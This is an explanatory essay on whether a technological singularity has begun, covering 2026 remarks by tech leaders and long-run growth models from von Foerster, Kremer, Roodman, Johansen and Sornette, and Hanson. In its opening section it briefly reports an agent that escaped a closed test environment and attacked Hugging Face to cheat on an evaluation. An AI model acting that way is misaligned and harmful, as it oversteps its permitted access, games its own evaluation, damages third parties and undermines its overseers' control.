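# Is a technological singularity already underway? The evidence from long-run growth and economic tests

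## What the claim says, and what growth faster than exponential means

A technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which technology, most often through machines that improve themselves, advances so fast that human affairs change beyond recognition. Most people who have written about it placed it in the future and disagreed about the decade. A smaller group holds that it has already started. They first argued this from long-run growth, pointing to centuries in which the world's population, output, computing power and knowledge grew at rates that kept rising. Their newer argument, which several heads of technology companies took up in 2026, is based on artificial intelligence (AI).

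### Who says it has begun

In July 2026, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said on the podcast *Relentless*, "We are now, like, in the singularity." *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported the remark along with a post by Elon Musk, "We are in the Singularity." Musk was responding to news of recent AI advances, including an incident the week before in which an agent running on two OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on an evaluation.

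Others have chosen their words more carefully. According to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026), Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, places us "in the foothills of the singularity", and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, prefers the phrase "the AI exponential". Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark went further in October, in a lecture at an International Monetary Fund meeting. His introduction to the text, *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun* (Clark, 2026), called it evident that "we're in the early stages of the singularity". In late November, *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Silicon Valley's leaders generally shared this view and thought AI was now driving change faster than people can keep up.

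In an August letter, the payments company Stripe (2026) told its investors that it had "decided that January 1st marked the beginning of the singularity" and had operated on that basis since. Stripe also came closest to offering economic evidence, citing a large increase in the rate at which people start new firms and 41% growth in its own net revenue for the first half of the year. This is thin support for a claim about the world economy. Stripe itself attributes its customers' fast growth partly to selection, since innovative businesses are more likely to choose Stripe, and an increase in the number of companies need not mean an increase in economic output.

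Critics answered quickly. Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a singularity would require an AI that sets its own goals and can sustain itself. The agent that attacked Hugging Face was carrying out a task people had given it, and OpenAI was able to shut it down. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, argued in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* that intelligence has many dimensions and that machines have advanced much further on some than on others. He also argued that there will probably never be a single moment that counts as the singularity.

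### What "already underway" can mean

Someone who says that the singularity is underway may mean that an acceleration that began centuries ago is continuing. The blog post *The scary, scary singularity* (2026), which draws on the essayist Scott Alexander, gives the usual figures. Counting from 1600, the world economy took about 210 years to double and then about 70 years to double again, and the doubling that ended in the mid-1960s took 15. Each doubling since has taken about 20 years, so anyone who believes the trend continues has to treat the last six decades as a pause. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, describes a related difficulty. World output accelerated over 10,000 years, but output per person in the most advanced economies has grown at a constant rate for 150 years. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in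 the growth rate*, thinks a pause is hard to rule out, because economists have no simple theory of why growth in those economies has been so steady.

Altman, Clark and Stripe mean instead that a new take-off has begun. When Altman published his essay "The Gentle Singularity", Fortune (2025) explained that "takeoff" is the AI world's term for the moment AI begins to improve itself. Such a take-off could follow sixty years of perfectly steady growth, and the evidence for it would be a recent break in some trend. *The scary, scary singularity* takes the possibility seriously but finds no sign that AI has sped up world economic growth.

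The transition may instead lie in the past. On this view, the great change of pace was the industrial revolution, driven by a feedback loop in which more people had more ideas and better technology fed more people. The loop weakened in the 1960s, when families began to have fewer children. Some of the record fits. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) finds that growth in the nineteenth century was faster than predicted even by a model with built-in acceleration, and that growth since 1990 has been slower than the model predicts. Someone who holds this view can also believe in a take-off, because a new loop through AI could have begun after the old one through population ended, but cannot consistently believe that the old acceleration never stopped.

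Talk of an "event horizon" confuses the issue. The term means the boundary of a black hole, from behind which nothing returns, and people who say that we have passed it usually mean that nobody can now stop the process. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, allowed that a singularity might already be unavoidable, and compared humanity to a spaceship that could escape a black hole in principle but lacks the engines to do it. A singularity could be unavoidable even in a year of ordinary growth, so growth statistics cannot test this claim.

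### Four senses of "singularity"

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a quantity becomes infinite or an expression stops making sense. Hutter uses this strict meaning, defining a singularity as "infinite change of an observable quantity in finite time". A curve fitted to data has a singularity in this sense if it goes to infinity at a particular date. That singularity is a property of the equation, and the world may not follow the equation up to that date.

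*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) starts from a 1965 passage in which the mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines", and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. This is the sense of singularity closest to the current statements. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic reports "early signs" of AI building itself, and Clark puts the chance that an AI model will fully train its own successor by the end of 2028 above 60%. AI was not yet doing this on its own by August 2026. Axios noted that people still chose the research goals, checked the results and ran the computing infrastructure.

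Vernor Vinge, the science-fiction writer and mathematician who did most to spread the term, used "singularity" to mean a point beyond which prediction fails. He wrote in 1993 that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that soon afterwards "the human era will be ended". Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*, apply Vinge's definition to Altman's claim and conclude that present AI does not meet it. Where prediction fails depends on the observer. Hutter argues that people outside an accelerating society of software minds would soon be unable to follow it and might see only an odd physical process that resembled noise, while for the minds inside, life could feel much as before if everything sped up uniformly. This sense of singularity is the hardest to check because no growth series measures unpredictability.

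Economists use "singularity" to mean a sharp and lasting jump in economic growth caused by machines. William Nordhaus dates its start to when growth exceeds 20% a year, and Davidson sets the threshold for "explosive growth" at 30%.

In practice, an intelligence explosion and a jump in growth could each happen without the other, and neither requires anything to become infinite. An intelligence explosion inside a few laboratories might not affect economic output for years, because companies would first have to reorganise their work and people would have to decide when to trust the machines. A jump in growth would not need superhuman minds. *The scary, scary singularity* points out that very large numbers of AI workers with only human ability might be enough.

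Tests of the economic sense use a few standard quantities. Gross world product (GWP) is the value of everything the world economy produces in a year, adjusted for inflation; Roodman puts it at $74 trillion for 2019, in 1990 dollars. Total factor productivity (TFP) growth is the output growth that remains after accounting for growth in labour and capital, and economists treat it as a rough measure of improvements in technology and organisation. The labour share is the part of total income that pays for work, and the capital share is the part that goes to the owners of everything else. The machine share is the part of the capital share earned by equipment, robots, computers and software, excluding land, buildings and pure profit.

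### The arithmetic of accelerating growth

Exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate. A quantity that grows exponentially always takes the same time to double, however large it has become. Growth is super-exponential when the percentage rate itself keeps rising, so that doubling times shrink. A single formula covers the most common cases. Let y be the size of the thing that grows, say GWP, and let its growth rate be

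g = k·y^B

where k is a constant and B measures how strongly the growth rate responds to size. With B = 0 size makes no difference and growth is exponential. With B below 0 growth slows as y gets larger. With any B above 0, growth is hyperbolic: it is super-exponential, and the curve reaches infinity at a finite date.

Roodman, following the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and colleagues, interprets B in terms of contact between people. Two populations that each grow by 2% a year also grow by 2% taken together, so exponential growth requires no contact between them. A positive B means that contact speeds growth. If people copy one another's inventions, a larger population gives each member more to copy, and the whole grows faster than its parts would separately.

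The finite date follows in two steps. The growth rate is the yearly increase divided by y, so the yearly increase is dy/dt = k·y^(1+B). Now follow the quantity y^(−B), which gets smaller as y gets larger. Its rate of change works out at −B·k, a constant, which means that it falls in a straight line. A straight falling line reaches zero, and y^(−B) can be zero only if y is infinite. Dividing the starting height of the line by its slope gives the time this takes:

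time left to infinity = 1/(B·g)

where g is the growth rate today. Take growth of 3% a year, a little below the pace at which GWP doubled between 2000 and 2019. With B = 1 the time left is 1/0.03, or about 33 years. With B = 0.55, which is Roodman's preferred estimate for GWP since 10,000 BCE, it is 1/(0.55 × 0.03), or about 61 years.

Infinitely many doublings fit into so short a span because each is shorter than the last by a constant factor. Each time y doubles, the growth rate rises by a factor of 2^B, so the next doubling takes only 2^(−B) times as long. That is half as long for B = 1 and about 0.68 times as long for B = 0.55.

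| Starting from 3% growth | B = 0 (exponential) | B = 0.55 | B = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 23.1 years | 19.2 years | 16.7 years |
| Second doubling | 23.1 years | 13.1 years | 8.3 years |
| Third doubling | 23.1 years | 9.0 years | 4.2 years |
| Fourth doubling | 23.1 years | 6.1 years | 2.1 years |
| Fifth doubling | 23.1 years | 4.2 years | 1.0 years |
| All later doublings together | no end | 9.0 years | 1.0 years |

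For a given B, the time left until the singularity depends only on the current growth rate, not on the size of the economy. If growth stays at 3% for ten years and B = 1, the formula gives 33 years at both the start and the end of the decade, so the predicted date becomes ten years later. A long run of steady growth is therefore evidence against a positive B, at least for the period it covers.

### Super-exponential growth with no singularity

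In the formula above, everything that grows faster than exponentially also reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord shows that this is an artefact of the formula. Suppose more generally that a quantity A grows according to dA/dt = f(A), where f can be any positive function. Growth is super-exponential if f(A)/A, the growth rate, eventually passes every fixed level as A increases. Whether there is also a singularity depends on how long the climb takes. Near the height A, a small further rise dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times from the starting level A₀ all the way to infinity gives

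t* = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from A₀ to ∞

and the curve has a singularity exactly when this sum is finite.

For f(A) = k·A^(1+B), the integral comes to 1/(B·g), as before. If dA/dt = A·log A, the growth rate is log A, which rises without limit, so the growth is super-exponential. But the integral of 1/(A·log A) is log(log A), which also increases without limit, though extremely slowly, so A does not reach infinity in finite time. Growth is instead doubly exponential, which means that the logarithm of A grows exponentially, and so does the growth rate. If growth of 3% a year itself rose by 2% of its value each year, it would reach 6% after about 35 years and 12% after about 70, and would keep rising with no final date. On the B = 1 hyperbola, growth would pass 6% in 17 years and become infinite in 33.

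The functions that give faster-than-exponential growth without a singularity lie in a very thin band, above A but below A^1.001 or any other power greater than one. Even A·(log A)² produces a singularity. Ord concedes that the band is thin, and that a mild tendency for ideas to become harder to find could push growth out of it. But the band looks negligible only if one assumes a power law and draws the exponent at random. A·log A can arise in ordinary ways. If A is the number of AI researchers, and each contributes in proportion to log A because they learn a little from one another, their total contribution is proportional to A·log A. The economist Ronald Lee's model of population and technology, which Roodman discusses, also yields double exponentials. Ord argues further that growth without a singularity becomes the normal case once one allows for the time each round of improvement takes.

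Ord points out that if a measure of AI ability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next, 30% the month after and so on, it would never reach infinity at a finite date, though many people would see a singularity coming. The integral runs over all values of A up to infinity, but data cover only a finite range, and beyond it slow growth can speed up and fast growth can fade. Ord concludes that without strong assumptions about the form of f, measurements of growth so far can neither confirm nor exclude an explosion. Rising growth rates are still evidence for one, but the date at which a hyperbolic fit reaches infinity results in large part from the choice to fit a hyperbola.

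### What to make of an infinite date

Hardly anyone expects output or intelligence to become infinite, and Ord is not sure that anyone in the field does. Ray Kurzweil, whose books made the singularity famous, preferred the A·log A form because he found it hard to see how one could get "infinite knowledge, or infinite information processing, from a finite world". Hutter adds that modern physics poses severe barriers to infinite computation in finite time.

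There are harmless exceptions. Ord gives the example of the average time a machine runs between mistakes, which becomes infinite, without any paradox, when the machine's success rate reaches 100%. Whether a predicted infinity is a problem therefore depends on what the vertical axis measures. Acceleration also depends on the choice of scale, since a quantity can grow super-exponentially while its logarithm does not, and nobody has settled which scale is the natural one for knowledge or intelligence.

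If a quantity cannot become infinite, a hyperbola must stop describing it before the date at which the curve reaches infinity. It can still be a good description for a limited time, and because it climbs so steeply, even a short period may cover an enormous range of sizes. Exponential curves describe the early spread of an epidemic very well, although every epidemic runs out of people to infect. Some effect that was tiny at the start, such as crowding, grows until it dominates and the curve flattens. Hutter similarly argues that today's computers are so far below physical limits that a process which stopped at those limits would still leave a vastly different world.

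The date then marks the latest time by which something must change. *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, a tongue-in-cheek exercise from 2026, fits a hyperbola to several measures of AI activity and concludes that either the system turns into something new or it levels off and the hyperbola was wrong. (One of its series has only two data points and the curve has two adjustable numbers, so the perfect fit is not evidence of a hyperbola.) Roodman's interpretation of the GWP curve is more serious but similar. Output will not become infinite, but it might rise enormously, most likely because of AI, or collapse if growth destroys something it depends on. In either case, the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest.

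The hyperbola can be tested before its final date. With B = 1, growth passes 10% a year ten years before that date and 20% five years before it. With B = 0.55, growth passes those rates about 18 and 9 years before it.

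## Curves fitted to world population and output

The best-known hyperbola of this kind has the world's population reaching infinity on 13 November 2026. Heinz von Foerster and two of his students, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published it in *Science* in November 1960 as "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". The historian Alan MacEachern recalls in Mapping Ignorance's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026) that the outlandish claim won the article wide public attention, and that scientists also took it seriously because its research and mathematics seemed sound. Later researchers fitted similar curves to longer records, and to output as well as population. Those curves reach infinity on dates from 2026 to 2078.

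### The 1960 equation

Biologists usually assume that crowding slows population growth because more animals compete for the same food. Von Foerster and his students thought that people might be an exception. Because people can talk to one another and combine their efforts, a larger population may be better at producing food and fending off hazards. *Global population crisis scenarios predicted by the most general dynamic model* (Zaccone and Trachenko, 2025) describes population growth as a game between humanity and nature, in which humanity plays better as its numbers grow. The growth rate should then rise with population.

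To test this, the three took 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and estimated how strongly growth responded to size. The best fit was

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the calendar year. The exponent is so close to 1 that population is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left. In the notation used above, B is 1/0.99, or about 1.01. Each doubling uses up about half of the remaining time. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, works out how quickly the doubling time would shrink: from about 30 years in 1960 to five years in 2016 and only six months in late 2025.

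The historical estimates typically lay within about 7% of the curve. Von Foerster and his students also claimed that Napoleon could have used the equation and the population figures of his day to find the date to within 30 years, and Charlemagne to within 300.

The year 2026.87 falls in mid-November, but the fit had an uncertainty of 5.5 years either way, so the forecast ranged from spring 2021 to spring 2032. The exact day was a joke, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explained to Gibbs (2026) in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*. The 5.5 years also calls for some caution, because Roodman finds it unclear how anyone carried out such a fit in the age of the slide rule. He suspects that von Foerster and his two coauthors chose a date somewhat informally and then fitted the rest of the equation around it.

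Luis Rocha, who discussed the article with von Foerster, writes in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (Rocha, 2026) that its prediction of an infinite population was a tongue-in-cheek warning. Von Foerster wanted people to act on population growth before finite resources forced them to. The article ended by calling for a "people-stat", a mechanism to hold population steady, which in 1960 meant cutting the birth rate by about half.

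### Why growth would rise with population

The 1960 article gave a reason why cooperation might speed growth, but no economic model. The economist Michael Kremer supplied one in 1993, building on work by Ronald Lee. The simplest version requires three assumptions.

The first is about production. Let output Y depend on technology A and population P, with a fixed amount of land:

Y = A·P^α, with α between 0 and 1

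More people produce more, but less than proportionally, because each has less land to work with. Income per person is Y/P = A·P^(α−1), which falls as population grows.

The second assumption comes from the economist Thomas Malthus. When income is above some subsistence level m, more children survive and population grows. When income is below m, population shrinks. Population therefore settles where income equals m, which is at

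P = (A/m)^(1/(1−α))

Better technology leads to more people at the same standard of living. If α is 2/3, the exponent is 3, so technology that is 10% better feeds 33% more people. For small changes, population grows three times as fast as technology.

The third assumption is about ideas. Suppose that each person has the same small chance of inventing something and that everybody can use every invention. Twice as many people then produce twice as many inventions, and the growth rate of technology is proportional to population, say c·P. Since population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology,

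growth rate of P = c·P/(1−α)

This is the hyperbolic equation with B = 1, almost exactly what von Foerster and his students had found by fitting.

The argument can also hold even if ideas get much harder to find. If each advance makes the next one harder, so that technology grows at the rate c·P·A^(−β), where β measures how fast ideas get harder to find, the same steps give B = 1 − β(1−α). With α at 2/3, growth keeps accelerating as long as β is below 3. It accelerates more slowly than before, but population in the model still becomes infinite at a finite date.

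Kremer tested the theory on a population series running from a million years ago to 1960. According to Roodman, Kremer tried to explain the growth rate over each interval by the size of the population, which is a more demanding test than fitting a smooth curve to the totals. He estimated B at 1.22, with a standard error of 0.11. By this estimate, growth rose slightly more than in proportion to population.

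The choice to stop in 1960 matters a great deal. In autumn 2026, *Science* published a retrospective on the doomsday equation, Javier Birchenall's "Demographic 'doomsday' misses the mark". TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026) reports the retrospective's main finding about Kremer, which is that adding United Nations figures up to 2023 weakens the association between population and growth. The new figures cover a tiny part of the million-year series, but they strongly influence the estimate because they include the largest populations ever. The oldest figures depend on thin archaeological evidence.

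### Fits that gave a later date

By the end of the twentieth century, population growth had been slowing for almost thirty years, and fits of the same kind gave later dates. Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, used United Nations population figures from the year 0 to 1998, an estimate of world output for the same period, and several stock indices, including a version of the Dow Jones index that starts in 1790. Their basic equation was

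p(t) = a + b·(t_c − t)^z

where t_c is the date of the singularity and a negative z sends the curve to infinity there. For population, the best fit put t_c at 2078 and z at −1.9. That value of z corresponds to a B of 1/1.9, or about 0.53, roughly half the figure from 1960.

Johansen and Sornette had little confidence in the 2078 date. When they fixed the date at 2030, 2040 or 2050, the curve still captured the acceleration of recent centuries. Later dates fit the recent data better and the early data worse, and many combinations of date and exponent fit almost equally well. To narrow the range, they added oscillations that become more frequent as the final date approaches, a pattern physicists have found near singularities in other systems. With these added, the fits to population and to the economic series both gave 2052, plus or minus ten years.

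Two features of the fits make the agreement between different series less impressive. Oscillations let a curve follow fluctuations in the data more closely, and adding them moved the population date by 26 years, well over twice the stated margin. Johansen and Sornette also fitted the economic curves to the logarithm of output, partly to reduce the effect of inflation. If the logarithm of output follows a hyperbola, output itself grows far faster than a hyperbola. Population and output could therefore share a final date without following the same law of growth.

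They took the singularity as a sign of an abrupt change of regime, not as a forecast of infinite population, and suggested that the change had already begun. Population growth peaked around 1970, some 80 years before 2052, a gap of only 4% of the period they studied. They argued that a finite system would round off the approach to a singularity in this way. That may be right, but it makes the claim hard to refute, because rising growth would count as evidence that a singularity is coming and falling growth as evidence that it has nearly arrived.

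### Roodman's model of output with random shocks

In his essay for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, Roodman explains that he fitted output instead of population because output seems to him a better indicator of how much a society can innovate. His series for gross world product (GWP) starts in 10,000 BCE at $1.6 billion, which is 4 million people times $400 a year, a standard estimate of subsistence income. But until about 1800 most people lived barely above subsistence, so early GWP is largely a population estimate multiplied by a constant. The long fit to output is therefore a much less independent check on the population fits than it appears.

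The new element in Roodman's model is chance. At every moment,

growth rate of GWP = s·y^B + δ + a random shock

where y is GWP, s·y^B is the feedback from size to growth, and δ is a constant that covers such things as depreciation. (This is Roodman's informal version; the exact one uses the mathematics that financial economists developed for pricing options.) A shock changes the size of the economy, and size affects all later growth, so luck compounds. If somebody had invented the wheel a thousand years earlier, every later development might have come sooner as well. Kremer's statistical method, by contrast, attached a separate error to each observed growth rate and did not follow its effects into later periods. Roodman's approach also copes better with uneven data. The first two points in his series are 5,000 years apart and the last two are nine years apart.

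Roodman estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, and ran the fitted model many times from 10,000 BCE. In one of twenty sampled histories, output exploded before 3000 BCE, while in others it had not exploded by 5000 CE. The median year of explosion across all runs was 1527. When he started the model from actual GWP in 2019, the median was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. The probability that output never explodes was about 1 in 10^69, although Roodman had hoped that randomness would make an explosion possible without making it inevitable. The probability is so small because the equation drives output upwards so strongly, and the calculation assumes that the equation continues to hold, which is the main thing in doubt.

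Roodman's own checks give reason to doubt the model. He fitted it to data up to 1700, simulated many paths forward, and found that actual GWP in 1820, $741 billion, was at the 95th percentile of the simulations. The figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile, although the fit for 1870 already included the fast growth up to 1820. The four figures since 1990 were all low. If the model were correct, the 14 percentiles from these tests would be spread evenly between 0 and 100, with no connection between one and the next. Three very high results in a row, and later four low ones, suggest that growth changed pattern during the nineteenth century and again recently, which an equation with a single B for twelve thousand years cannot easily accommodate.

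The date of 2047 is also earlier than present growth would suggest. The calculation in the previous section used an observed growth rate of 3% and B = 0.55, and gave 61 years to infinity, or 2080 if counted from 2019. Roodman's calculation starts instead from the size of the economy and works out how fast an economy of that size should be growing if the historical pattern holds. To reach infinity 28 years after 2019, with B at 0.55, output would have to have grown by 1/(0.55 × 28), or about 6.5% a year, in 2019. But GWP doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is growth of about 3.7% a year. Roodman's forecast therefore requires growth to return immediately to the historical pattern, which it had already fallen below.

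The power-law curve that Roodman draws towards 2047 can be tested against world output well before the 2040s, because the gap between the curve and steady growth should widen quickly. In 1990 dollars, the curve is at about $140 trillion in 2026 and reaches $500 trillion in 2037. Growth of 3% a year since 2019 would have produced about $90 trillion by 2026.

In one simulation, Roodman added natural resources, which sunlight slowly replenishes and economic activity uses up. Growth took off as before, but the economy then exhausted its resources and collapsed. For thousands of simulated years before the take-off, it resembled an economy whose output was heading towards infinity. A historical record of accelerating growth is therefore consistent with a later collapse as well as with explosive growth.

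### When population left the curve

The 1960 forecast did well for decades. Conventional demographic forecasts repeatedly came out too low in the 1960s and 1970s, as TechSpot notes, and the hyperbola did better. In *Papers on World Population*, Umpleby lists follow-up papers including James Serrin's "Is Doomsday on Target?" (1975) and his own "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" (1987).

Accounts differ on when the forecast failed. TechSpot dates the end of the close fit to the late 1970s. MacEachern says population fell behind the forecast around 1993, but Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found it still ahead in 1994. These accounts can be checked against the dates Johansen and Sornette give for when world population passed each billion. The table compares those dates with the 1960 equation, evaluated at the middle of each year.

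| Year | Population on the 1960 curve | Actual population | Actual compared with curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3 billion | 7% above |
| 1974 | 3.6 billion | 4 billion | 12% above |
| 1987 | 4.7 billion | 5 billion | 6% above |
| 1999 | 6.8 billion | 6 billion | 11% below |

A straight line between the last two milestones crosses the curve at about the start of 1993, which supports MacEachern's date. Willms's date is about a year later, and a slightly different population estimate would account for the difference.

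The earlier date of the late 1970s makes sense if one looks at growth rates instead of totals. Between 1960 and 1974, population grew by an average of 2.1% a year, while the curve rose by only 1.7%. Between 1974 and 1987, population grew by 1.7% a year and the curve by 2.2%. Population had built up such a lead that the curve did not overtake it until about 1993. Anyone who checked only the totals would therefore have thought the equation still held for some fifteen years after the mechanism behind it had stopped working.

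The departure from the curve showed earlier in growth rates. According to Roodman's essay for Open Philanthropy, population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had fallen by half by 2020. With B close to 1, the time left until the curve reaches infinity is about one divided by the growth rate. That was 48 years at the 1968 peak, which pointed to 2016, ten years before doomsday. By 2020, with the growth rate halved, it was nearly a century.

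The date passed uneventfully. TechSpot expected a world population of about 8.3 billion in mid-November 2026. The 1960 curve had reached that level in 2004. The stated margin of error extends to 2032, but a population growing by about 1% a year takes about 70 years to double.

Recent re-analyses agree that a hyperbola described world population well only for a time, but they differ from the 1960 article on how long. Drozd-Rzoska, Sojecka and Rzoska (2025), in *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene*, compiled 206 population figures since 10,000 BCE and calculated the growth rate at each point. On a hyperbola, one divided by the growth rate falls in a straight line and reaches zero at the final date. They found that the data followed such a line from about 1680 to 1966, with some disturbance before 1790, and that the line reaches zero in 2026. Before 1680, growth was sometimes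 only exponential for several centuries, and population hardly grew during the Roman Empire and around the Black Death.

After 1966 the growth rate declined steadily. Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues describe the new pattern as "reversed criticality", in which population is proportional to (t − 1919)^1.1. Because the exponent is close to 1, the formula is nearly a straight line, with roughly the same number of people added each year. The table shows the same pattern, since each of the last two increases of a billion people took 12 or 13 years.

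Yakovenko (2025), in *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, found a similar break with a different method. He plotted one divided by population, which also falls in a straight line on a hyperbola with B = 1. The line began around 1700 and would have reached zero in 2030, but the data bent away from it in the twenty-first century. Yakovenko attributes the hyperbolic period to the Industrial Revolution and the mass use of fossil fuels, because from 1700 to 2000 population rose in step with the carbon dioxide people had added to the atmosphere. His new curve replaces the singularity with a population peak in 2030. Because the curve is symmetrical, it also implies that population will return to its 2000 level by 2060. The data so far show the bend but not a decline after a peak, so that part of the forecast depends on the function he chose.

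Zaccone and Trachenko fitted another equation, in which the growth rate is an exponential function of population. They too found a change around 1970. Before then, growth sped up as population rose, and afterwards it slowed as population rose. Had the earlier pattern continued, their equation would have gone to infinity as early as 2053. All three groups found a break in the last third of the twentieth century or soon after, so that finding is robust, but the singularity dates they projected without the break (2026, 2030 and 2053) vary with the equation.

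The smoothness of these modern fits is also somewhat suspect. Drozd-Rzoska and colleagues had to reconcile conflicting sources and filter the figures repeatedly before they could calculate growth rates, so their 206 points are not all independent measurements. This matters little for the period since 1950, which has good counts and includes the reversal.

### The demographic transition and the case for a restart

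The demographic transition, the historical change from high birth and death rates to low ones, ended the hyperbolic growth of population. According to Roodman, the worldwide average fell from 4.97 births per woman in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s. TechSpot reports that by the 1980s, birth rates in developed countries were too low to replace the population. Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children. This is true of the equation but less true of the article, which closed by urging people to have fewer children. The article called for a birth rate of about half the 1960 level, and Mapping Ignorance puts today's rate at slightly less than half that level.

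The transition breaks the second assumption of Kremer's model. Better technology began to lead to higher incomes and smaller families instead of more people. One leading explanation, which Roodman takes from the economist Oded Galor, is that advancing technology raised the value of education, so parents had fewer children and invested more in each. If so, the loop undermined itself, because advancing technology had pushed population up for thousands of years but began to hold it down once technology passed a certain level. Lee's model, which Kremer adapted, already allowed for this.

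Alexander (2019), in *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled*, concludes that the approach to a singularity ended when population growth slowed. The industrial economy could use machinery to make up for some of the lost population growth, but its supply of new researchers still depended on births.

The evidence for this view is about as good as historical evidence gets for population, but weaker for output. If the population loop had been driving the leading economies towards a singularity until the 1960s, their income per person should have grown faster and faster until then, but it did not. Roodman points out that in the United States population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while income per person grew at a fairly steady average of 1.7%. Ideas cross borders, so world population may be what matters, but that would not explain why American growth stayed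 steady while world population growth accelerated for a century and a half.

An opposing reply is that the loop does not need births, because societies can invest output directly in research. Roodman gives a numerical example. An economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, education and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, investment doubles all four. Doubling the first three doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to four units. Investment then quadruples along with output, so each input rises by four units, from two to six. Because each input has tripled, output rises ninefold in the second generation, to 36, after quadrupling in the first.

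In this example, labour grows along with everything else, as though money could buy people. In rich countries, money has bought factories, schools and laboratories, but the population has grown slowly or not at all. That may be why world economic growth has not sped up since the 1960s, even though the economy has become much larger. Alexander suggests that AI able to do research would turn money into researchers, restoring the feedback loop that the demographic transition broke.

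The old curves provide little evidence about when such a restart would happen or how fast it would be. Roodman estimated the strength of the feedback from a record in which growth depended mostly on births, and a human generation takes decades. Copying a program takes far less time, but machines that do research would need chips, electricity and laboratories, which take time to build. If a new loop starts, its date could fall well before or long after 2047.

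## What economic history says about earlier accelerations

When the only data are rough estimates spaced centuries apart, a smooth acceleration in growth and two or three sudden jumps can fit them about equally well. If growth accelerated smoothly, the steady decades since the 1960s are a pause in that acceleration. If growth instead jumped when people took up farming and again when they industrialised, and held roughly steady in between, then there has been no centuries-long acceleration, and a singularity today would need a new jump.

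### Hanson's growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson modeled two million years of world output as a sum of exponential curves, each representing one way of life with its own constant growth rate. A faster curve starts tiny, overtakes the slower one and then sets the growth rate of the whole economy. For data, Hanson used a series of world output that the economic historian Brad DeLong had derived from population estimates, and replaced the oldest figures with newer ones from genetics, which gave him 54 data points.

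A sum of four exponentials missed the data by 1.8% on average, against 10% for the best hyperbola, which went to infinity in 2004. But one of the four, with a doubling time of 58 years, corresponded to nothing in particular in history. Hanson thought it was there only to smooth the passage from farming to industry, so he tried a formula that lets each passage be sudden or gradual:

output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

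Here x is the old mode's output and y is the new mode's. When a = 1, the two add up. A higher a makes the switch more abrupt, and an a close to zero makes it more gradual. Three modes were now enough.

| Mode | Doubling time | Became the largest | Doublings of world output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BCE | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | more than 9.2 |

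Hanson's estimate of *a*, which measures how sharp a transition is, was 2.4 for farming and 0.094 for industry. The sharp switch to farming makes sense because farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour. The shift to industry was more gradual because better farming freed workers for industry and industrial techniques spread to farms, so the two grew together for a long time. In this model, industry overtakes the old economy only in 2020. When Hanson wrote, the world economy was doubling about every 15 years and still had to speed up to reach industry's own growth rate.

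Hanson then asked what a fourth mode would look like if it resembled the earlier ones. Farming doubled output about 246 times as fast as hunting, and industry about 144 times as fast as farming. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by those factors gives a new doubling time of 1.3 or 2.3 weeks. To estimate the date, he compared how many doublings each mode had lasted. Industry had already lasted more doublings than either earlier mode, so by those precedents the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. When he used the 16 doublings of animal brain size before humans appeared as another precedent, he got 2072. He also sketched a transition that first becomes noticeable in 2041, in which the economy grows within six years by a larger factor than it had in the previous two million years.

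These forecasts extrapolate from two transitions. The hunting mode is essentially a line through three population estimates, and brain size is not an economic quantity. Growth since 2000 also doesn't match the details of the forecasts. Under the formula, the economy grows at the average of the old and new modes' rates in the year when the two are equal in size, so world growth should have been about 5.5% in 2020 and only slightly lower in 2000. Output grew by about 3.7% a year between 2000 and 2019. If output keeps doubling every twenty years, the sixteenth doubling of the industrial era will come in the 2130s.

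Hanson tested the models by fitting them only to data up to 1900. The sum of four exponentials predicted that output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold. The three-mode version, which he preferred, predicted only 22-fold growth because it dated the arrival of industry forty years too late. He concluded that such models estimate growth rates better than dates.

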